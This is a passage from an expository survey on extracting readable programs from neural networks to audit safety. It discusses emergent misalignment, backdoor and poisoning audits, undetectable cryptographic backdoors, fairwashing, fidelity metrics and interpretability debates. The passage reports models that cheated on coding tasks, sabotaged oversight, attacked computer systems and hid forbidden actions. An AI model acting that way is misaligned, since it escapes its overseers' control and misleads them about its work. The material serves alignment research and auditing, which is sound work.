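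An extracted program would also have to predict what kind of harm each answer does. Wang and colleagues found that steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did lead to factual errors. Models trained on different bad data misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any one model's pattern.

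Some of this variation is predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal state on each question before the bad training to predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. This is closer to what an extracted program must do, but the prediction still needs the network's internal state as input.

Many features besides the persona features change in these models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) classifies the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in several models. Most had no apparent connection with alignment and related to things like conversation structure. But in every model, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, and features for refusal and empathy fell.

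There are also doubts about the phenomenon itself. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment and leave the model largely unaffected by further risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the risky advice made the model misaligned again. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to an abrupt turn in the adapter's weights, but this turn appeared only in the first round of training.

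*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment also shift substantially when a different model or threshold scores the same answers. According to the paper, it is an open question why misalignment generalizes so broadly. The evidence for shared internal structure is fairly strong, especially where blocking or removing that structure prevents misalignment, but nobody has turned it into a program that predicts a model's answers.

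### Harmful intent and sparse autoencoders

The features of a sparse autoencoder are meant to be readable, so they are a natural first step toward a program. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these features help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They included new kinds of jailbreak to see whether a detector would still work on prompts unlike those it was trained on.

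They compared detectors built on the autoencoder's features with linear probes. A linear probe reads the internal state h directly and computes

score = w · h + b,

where labeled examples determine the weights w and the constant b. The team had hoped that a detector limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts. It did worse than the linear probes, which were nearly perfect on the new jailbreaks. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

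This result supports both sides of the argument about omitted behavior. Harmful intent was simple to read from the network's internal state, since a linear probe is a single direction. But a general-purpose translation of that state into readable features lost some of the safety-relevant information the probe used, even though that information had a simple form.

In comments on the work, the researcher Sam Marks argued that the test was weak evidence of how well the features describe the model, because even a perfect decomposition might not produce better classifiers than a direct probe. Nanda, one of the team, replied that the size of the gap suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts, and that the decision was also based on several other disappointing results.

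Another commenter pointed out that the labels reflected people's idea of harmful intent, while the model may use a slightly different concept. Accuracy on those labels matters for filtering prompts, but an extracted program must be faithful to the concept the model uses. The commenter suggested testing whether the features predict the model's later behavior, such as whether it will refuse.

Other evaluations of sparse autoencoders have also been discouraging. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used simpler methods to match the autoencoders' results on tasks such as spotting misleading correlations in data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from known features and found that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Wang and colleagues had more success because they knew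 which misbehavior to look for and had copies of the model from before and after it appeared.

### Audits from weights alone

In November 2026, Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute tried a harder kind of audit. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text, told it that one was poisoned, and asked which. Astra could not run code. The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared in its input. In one version of the test, the researchers mixed the poisoned examples in throughout training, and in another they added them afterwards.

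They also tested pairs of adapters for an 800-million-parameter model. In some pairs, one adapter gave the model a harmless persona, such as someone explaining things to a child, and the other made it lie constantly or run a scam. In other pairs, one adapter was harmless and the other contained a backdoor that made the model insert malicious links or refuse all help.

| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
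|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter with a malicious persona | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, extra-high reasoning effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

The last column assumes independent trials, which makes the successes look stronger than they are. The runs on each poisoned model all examined the same pair of models, and the persona trials used only four adapters.

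Astra never found a trigger or correctly described what a malicious model did. In the ten perfect runs, it noticed that a few rarely used tokens showed signs of training in only one of the two models, and mistook them for the trigger. Goworek and colleagues think these signs came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that someone had trained it to stop writing early.

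The malicious personas affected nearly every answer, and Astra identified them more often than chance. The adapters with backdoors behaved badly only when a keyword appeared, and Astra did no better than chance at identifying those. This fits the argument that sampling and ordinary inspection miss rare behavior, but it is only weak evidence about what a better audit could do, because the project lasted three days and Astra had no tools. Astra had also turned a Breakout network into an exact program, so its skill at reading a network that contains a tidy program did not carry over to finding a keyword in a trained one.

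### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better tools may not always reveal harmful behaviors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that someone who trains a classifier can sometimes plant a backdoor that no one else can feasibly detect. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

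Digital signatures can be used to hide a backdoor in any model from investigators who can only query it. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, so an investigator without the key has no practical way to find an input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. An extracted program fitted to the model's answers could therefore pass every test these investigators could run and still lack the backdoor.

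Another result shows that a backdoor can be hidden even from investigators who have the full weights and the training data. It applies only to certain learning methods that use randomly generated features, where the attacker tampers with the randomness. It rules out a general guarantee that reading the weights will reveal a backdoor, but it doesn't show that every trained language model could hide one in this way.

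*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a common type of attack cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. If the attacker can only add training examples labeled according to a hidden trigger rule, training has to learn the rule from those examples, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn from them. An investigator with equally many labeled examples of the same kind can run the same training procedure and obtain a detector that is just as accurate as the backdoor.

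Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, installing the backdoor and reconstructing its rule both became easier together as the number of examples grew. When the trigger used a rule designed to be cryptographically hard, success at both tasks stayed at chance.

But the investigator needs examples of the trigger, which the Turing Institute's audits failed to find. The reconstructed detector is also a trained network, so someone would still have to extract a readable rule from it.

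### Programs chosen to look fair

In all of these cases, the investigator wants a faithful account, but a company that has to justify its decisions may prefer a flattering one. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji et al., 2019) showed how someone could explain an unfair model with rules that look fair. Its algorithm, LaundryML, searches many possible rule lists for ones that both agree closely with the model and score well on a measure of fairness.

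An extracted program can have high fidelity and still hide a network's harmful behavior. In an invented example, a bank's network decides on 1,000 loan applications, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. It approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B. The bank publishes a simple program that makes the same decisions, except that it also approves 30 people from group B whom the network rejected, which raises that group's approval rate to 60%. The program matches 97% of the network's decisions but hides the difference in approval rates.

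| Applicants | Network approves | Program approves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (900) | 540 | 540 | 100% |
| Group B (100) | 30 | 60 | 70% |
| All (1,000) | 570 | 600 | 97% |

The gap between the two groups' approval rates, one measure of unfairness, is 30 percentage points for the network and zero for the program. The program is still 97% faithful, and its 30 disagreements with the network all concern people in group B whom the network turned down.

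More generally, let s be the smaller group's share of applicants and g the network's gap in approval rates. A program can remove the gap by changing decisions for a share g of the smaller group, so its fidelity can be as high as

1 − s × g.

If the two groups were equal in size and the gap were still 30 points, the overall score could be at most 85%. A high overall score can hide unfairness more easily when the disadvantaged group is smaller.

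Reporting fidelity separately for each group would expose this program, and an auditor with access to the network's decisions could measure the gap. Any of the 30 people could also notice that the published rules would have approved them. A bank can prevent this by choosing a different explanation for each person. In an example from *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), the bank tells a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have secured the loan, even though belonging to another demographic group would also have secured it. The applicant then has no grounds to contest the decision.

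Testing the program on new applicants may not help either. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such programs can still make a model's unfair decisions look fair for people who were not in the original sample, and that the same program can work for a different unfair model. They propose measuring the risk by finding the range of unfairness among all programs with high fidelity. If that range is wide, whoever picks the program can choose among very different levels of unfairness while keeping fidelity high.

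Nothing in extraction favors keeping the harmful cases, and a person who controls the extraction can deliberately favor removing them, which is a form of fairwashing.

### Triggers, blunders and deception

The evidence is clearest for planted triggers, one of the three meanings of "safety-relevant". The audits and the cryptographic proofs both support the view that an extracted program may lack a trigger because nobody can find the trigger in the network.

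The made-up answers about nonexistent places are blunders. The model's internal state distinguished invented names from real ones perfectly, so the relevant information was in a simple form, but that information did not determine whether the model would answer. A program containing only the test for invented names would miss most of these blunders. The results on invented names also provide little evidence about blunders with more complicated causes, such as misread medical images.

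Sustained deception has the least evidence. The adapters that always lied were trained to do so and did not need to adjust to what anyone believed. The closest case comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained a model to cheat on programming tasks. The model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature became more active, yet it scored 0% on their main misalignment test. This suggests that some deceptive behavior shares internal structure with more obvious misconduct, but it doesn't show which part of the network determines whom the model deceives or when.

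Refusal and unfair lending fall outside all three meanings. Refusal is a safeguard, and its direction matters because disabling it leaves harmful abilities unguarded. The lending network has no trigger, and its unfairness affects ordinary applications. The network itself doesn't mislead anyone, and the deception comes from how a person chooses to explain it.

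## How much of the behavior a program must reproduce

How faithful an extracted program has to be depends on whether people will use the program or the original network. A hospital could replace its network with the program, or it could keep running the network and cite the program as evidence that the network is safe. A disagreement between the two can be an improvement in the first case, but in the second it can mean that the network behaves dangerously in a way the program doesn't show.

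### Replacing a network or vouching for it

In 2004, Zhou distinguished extracting rules *using* a network, to get a readable system that replaces it, from extracting rules *for* a network, to explain one that stays in use. Zhou advised researchers to ignore fidelity in the first case and accuracy in the second. When the aim is explanation, a program more accurate than its network is undesirable because it can't show how the network works.

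A scientist can learn a lot from a program that explains half of a network's behavior. A program that a company offers as proof that its network is safe must reproduce more of it, because the proof doesn't cover any input on which the two disagree.

| Where they disagree | Program replaces network | Program vouches for network |
|---|---|---|
| The network is right | The change adds an error | Readers expect an error that never happens |
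| The program is right | The change removes an error | The network makes an error that readers don't expect |

The badly trained smoke alarm stays silent when all three detectors go off. Replacing the network with the program "alarm if at least two detectors have gone off" would fix this, but using that program to certify the network would leave the faulty alarm in the building.

A program that replaces a network has to perform the task well, and only running it shows whether it does, because fidelity doesn't reliably predict performance. Bewley describes decision trees trained to copy car-driving policies. The largest trees were over 99.9% accurate on unseen test cases, but medium-sized ones were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. In another case, trees copied from a network that plays a Mario game leveled off at about 30% less reward than the network, and doubling their size didn't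 help.

### The case for replacement

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make an ambitious case for replacing networks with verified code. They argue that networks are powerful because they are easy to train, not because they are a good way to run a finished algorithm. A small change in a network's weights makes a small change in its output, so training can improve it step by step, while a search through all possible Python programs has no similar guide. But once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary software should be able to run it just as efficiently.

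"Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI" proposes using AI to discover algorithms and turn them into code that carries a proof that it meets a specification. Special hardware would run only code with such a proof. People wouldn't need to trust the AI that found the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. One checker for the proof language Metamath is 300 lines of Python.

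That guarantee doesn't depend on fidelity. If the code provably meets the specification, it doesn't matter whether the network would have done the same thing. Infidelity may even help, because a backdoor that the extraction missed is discarded with the network.

A proof protects only against dangers that the specification covers. For example, the proof that Bastani and colleagues' repaired Pong tree never loses covers only the permitted starting positions. Some requirements are easy to state formally, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Tegmark and Omohundro start with problems that have clear specifications and set aside harder requirements, such as "don't drive humanity extinct". They want humans to keep control of the specification, with help from AI.

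Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that replacing a network with code will not reduce performance. That follows if the code reproduces everything useful that the network does, but nobody has produced such code for a language model. Even for two-digit addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark's later formulas for neurons in GPT-J lost about a quarter of the accuracy. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a language model could write the code directly, or a second AI could extract it from a trained network. They worry that an AI able to turn all of its own knowledge into code might have to be as capable as the systems they want to make safe.

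### Running only what people understand

In 2025, a commenter on Nanda's post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* proposed a version of the replacement idea. The commenter argued that understanding 99.9% of a model would be enough to rule out deception, because people could then run only the part they understood, and any deceptive circuit in the other 0.1% would never run. The commenter hoped that the reduced model would be good enough to automate research, or at least to oversee the original while researchers worked on the rest.

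The proposal avoids the hardest part of vouching, which is to show that the unexplained remainder is harmless. But it drew several objections.

One reply accepted the principle but pointed out that existing explanations cover only about 20–50% of the small parts of a model that they address. Some published figures are higher. Redwood Research's explanations of two induction heads recovered up to 91% of the loss, though only on tokens where induction tends to help. Huang and colleagues' programs matched whole networks on more than 90% of inputs, but each network had learned a single small task, and explanations of language models are still very far from reaching 99.9%.

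A partial version would also be less useful. If Greenblatt's 98% estimate is roughly right, a company that could run only 90% of its newest model might do better with an older model, even though that would be just as hard to interpret.

Another objection is that knowing a feature's label may not be enough to understand the feature. Each feature in a sparse autoencoder also has an exact numerical value, which may carry information the label doesn't mention. If the label says only whether a text is in French, recording that takes one bit, but a 32-bit value has room for 31 more, and later layers may use them. Anyone who runs the model with the exact values is therefore also using any information in those extra bits.

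A stricter test would replace each value with one predicted from the label alone, then check whether the model still works. The commenter who raised this objection thought a stricter definition of understanding might solve the problem.

The same commenter doubted that understanding each part would be enough even then. If 99.9% of a model includes a very long tail of heuristics, they may do something unforeseen in combination. A thousand heuristics can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, too many for anyone to examine by hand. The commenter also thought there was a more than 0.1% chance that a superintelligent model could deliberately hide something in a system people think they understand. The remaining concern was whether anyone could reach 99.9% at all.

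Leaving out the unexplained part removes only the dangers in that part. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan can address harmful combinations, because a proof about the whole program covers them, but only if the specification rules them out.

### A billion outputs

If the network stays in service, a verified program can still limit how much harm it does. The network can be harmful only where the program is harmful too or where the two disagree, so

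share of harmful network outputs ≤ share of harmful program outputs + share of disagreements.

Suppose the program provably never produces a harmful output, and its fidelity is 99.9%. Then at most 0.1% of the network's outputs are harmful on inputs from the distribution used to measure fidelity.

Whether 0.1% is acceptable depends on the number of outputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that companies test language models on hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. Over a billion outputs, a fidelity of 99.9% leaves

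0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 disagreements.

Using the 3/n rule, an investigator can also work out how many tests it takes to establish a given fidelity with 95% confidence, if none of the tests turns up a disagreement:

| Fidelity | Disagreements in a billion outputs | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 million | about 30 |
| 99% | 10 million | about 300 |
| 99.9% | 1 million | about 3,000 |
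| 99.9999% | 1,000 | about 3 million |
| 99.9999999% | 1 | about 3 billion |

The 90% threshold Huang and colleagues chose is reasonable for deciding whether a program captures what a small network learned. The same threshold would leave 100 million outputs unexamined if it were used as an assurance about a widely used product. Establishing the fidelity in the last row by random testing would require three times as many tests as the deployment has outputs.

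### Weighting disagreements by harm

Most of those million disagreements might be trivial, such as "about 40" instead of "roughly 40". But if one in 10,000 is dangerous, the million includes 100 dangerous outputs. Fidelity weights every disagreement equally, so two programs with a million disagreements each get the same score, even if one misses those 100 outputs and the other gets them all right.

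A more useful measure is harm-weighted disagreement:

H = Σ p(x) × d(x) × h(x),

summed over all inputs x. Here p(x) is the probability of the input, d(x) is 1 if program and network disagree on it and 0 if they agree, and h(x) is the harm that the disagreement does. TREPAN's score for deciding where to grow a tree, reach times one minus fidelity, is the same product without the harm. VIPER's weights bring in a kind of harm, measured in points lost in a game. Bewley also allows for measuring fidelity only in situations that someone has picked out as important, which amounts to setting h(x) to zero everywhere else.

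Suppose a network correctly warns pharmacists about dangerous drug combinations, and a pharmacy chain that handles a million prescriptions a year wants to replace it with a readable program. A needless warning leads to a phone call, which counts as 1 unit of harm, and approving a fatal combination counts as 10,000 units.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 99.9% | 98% |
| Needless warnings | 990 | 20,000 |
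| Fatal combinations approved | 10 | 0 |
| Total harm | 100,990 | 20,000 |
| H | 0.101 | 0.020 |

Program B disagrees with the network 20 times as often but does about a fifth as much harm. This ranking holds for a wide range of the weights given to each harm, since Program B is better whenever a fatal combination counts for more than 1,901 phone calls.

The value of h(x) also depends on which system runs. If the program replaces the network, h(x) is the harm from the program's answer minus the harm from the network's, so it is negative when the program corrects a mistake. If the network keeps running, h(x) is the harm the network does beyond what people would expect from the program. In the pharmacy example, using Program A only to describe the network would make the network look worse than it is but hurt nobody, because the network gives the right answer in all 1,000 cases where they disagree.

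Estimating H is harder than estimating fidelity, because a few rare inputs can account for most of it. Ten fatal combinations in a million prescriptions are easy to miss. If investigators test 10,000 prescriptions at random, the chance that none of the ten turns up is

(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

About 90% of investigators would estimate H for Program A at about 0.001 and choose it over Program B. They would do better to test known dangerous combinations separately and weight each result by how often the combination occurs. This works only for harms that someone has thought of and can find examples of.

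### Forecasting behavior too rare to test

Jones and colleagues developed a way to estimate how often a known kind of harm will occur even when no test has produced it. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query may lead to a refusal thousands of times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a given behavior its elicitation probability. Two queries can both pass a test when one has a one in a billion chance of producing a harmful answer and the other has a one in a thousand chance, but measuring their elicitation probabilities reveals the difference.

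The method concentrates on the riskiest queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. They estimate both from the ten riskiest queries in a test and extend the curve to larger numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that C is 64 and k is 0.3:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
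|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 13% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably see nothing wrong. Among 100,000 queries, the riskiest would produce the behavior about one time in eight.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely several Claude models were to give harmful instructions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they give developers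 false confidence.

A second set of experiments covered ordinary use. The team wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that set a model up for a particular job, such as sales or medical advice. They gave the model multiple-choice questions that offered it the chance to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They focused on cases where no prompt in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than not. In those cases, forecasts of the bad answer's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, slightly less than the simpler method's 0.18. The option a model chooses on a questionnaire may not reflect what it does in open-ended work.

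Low probabilities also add up over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

Investigators could use the same approach to estimate how often a network will do something harmful that its extracted program never does, though Jones and colleagues didn't study extracted programs. Their forecasts extend to at most 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, and assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones, even though real attackers adapt. The method also requires that the network's behavior on the riskiest tested queries help predict its behavior on rarer ones. This may not hold for a password backdoor, because the elicitation probability can be practically zero for every query without the password.

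The alternative is to search for harmful behavior directly, for example by optimizing prompts to produce it. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in use, and can miss others by searching the wrong inputs.

### Running both systems

A company can also run the program and the network side by side. It uses their answer when they agree, and when they differ it has a person review the case or applies a cautious default. One suggested use of the 99.9% model, overseeing the original, is similar.

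This arrangement makes some omissions useful. Suppose a network contains a backdoor that the extracted program lacks because nobody found the trigger. When someone uses the trigger, the network's output changes but the program's doesn't, so the case goes to review even if the company didn't know about the backdoor.

Comparing a program with the network doesn't reveal errors that both make. The ideal program for finding the network's errors agrees with the network when it is right and disagrees when it is wrong, so perfect fidelity would make the comparison useless. Lal and Mithal's shortened rule list for nursery admissions roughly follows this pattern. It matched the network on 98.5% of all test cases, but on only 53.1% of the cases the network got wrong. Out of 10,000 applications, the network would make about 120 errors. Reviewers who checked the 150 applications on which the list and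 the network disagreed would find about 56 of those errors. They would miss the other 64, because the list makes the same mistakes. The full rule list always agrees with the network, so comparing the two would reveal none of the errors.

Review takes a lot of labor at scale. At 99.9% fidelity, a service with a billion outputs a day would send a million cases to review daily. At five minutes each, that is about 83,000 hours of work, or more than 10,000 people on eight-hour shifts. At 90% fidelity, it would take over a million people. Fidelity on ordinary inputs therefore still matters, because it determines how many reviewers are needed. If only 100 of the million cases are dangerous, each reviewer will see one about once every 100 working days, and may well have stopped paying close attention by then.

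Reviewed answers also arrive late, so the method can't be used for a car that has to brake immediately, unless the default action is safe. For language, the company also needs a way to decide whether two differently worded answers agree, and that judgment can be wrong. When the network and the program agree, the program alone would have given the same answer, so the network is useful only when they disagree and a reviewer can choose its answer instead. A company whose program is competent and verified might reasonably switch the network off.

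### Whether understanding has to be complete

Many researchers reject the idea that an explanation must pass some threshold to be worth having. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Nanda said in 2023 that explaining an important part of what a model does, or even the gist, may be enough. Another participant replied that the standard might have to be "many nines of reliability" instead of "better than 50%".

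Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since moved further toward partial understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a change from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites as an influential example Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested. Nanda also told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that people who understand something potentially dangerous are probably safer than people who don't.

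Nanda's *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* treats interpretability as one of several imperfect defenses, valuable because it may catch what the others miss. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of dangerous cases. Together they miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they fail on the same cases. So a program with modest fidelity can add a lot of safety if it exposes faults that ordinary testing misses.

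Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change, which Lindsey described in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026). The team's main long-term aim had been to break models down into understandable components and explain how they work together. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Part of the reason is that reading what models write is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This weakens the approach Greenblatt cited in 2023, which was to rule out problematic thinking by reading a model's reasoning. Lindsey argues that it also increases the urgency of improving, testing and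 deploying monitors that inspect a model's internal activations. The other reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to a particular action.

An investigation like this needs only a correct account of one decision, not a program that reproduces the whole model. Investigators can test that account by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the model acts differently.

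Leo Gao, who led the work on a 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4, defends the older goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares partial methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, but together they can mislead, whereas a proper debugger shows directly which assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks complete understanding would help most when different explanations predict the same outward behavior, as when a scheming model acts like an honest one. Gao also thinks it would be more likely to carry over to future models, or at least to give people warning before a safety method stops working.

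Gao cites smaller circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple language-model behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team now explains behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But these circuits come from models that the team trained from scratch to be easier to read, so they don't explain any existing model. Gao also says that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding anyone can devise. Gao sees this as a reason to keep going, because researchers can measure improvement for a long time before the tests become too easy.

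A commenter on Gao's post replied that complete understanding is unattainable, because models absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't solve the problem, because to be certain of the answer, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model could overturn it, which again involves the whole model. Weaker arguments can make an answer more likely without proving it, but the commenter found these hard to distinguish from the pragmatic approach.

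Another commenter warned that if developers select or train models using a partial signal, such as a detector for deceptive thoughts, they may end up with models whose deceptive thoughts it misses. A fuller explanation could show why the detector had stopped working and let developers correct the cause. An extracted program has the same weakness as the detector. If developers keep retraining a network until the extracted program looks harmless, they may only be moving the harmful behavior into the part of the network's behavior that the program doesn't reproduce.
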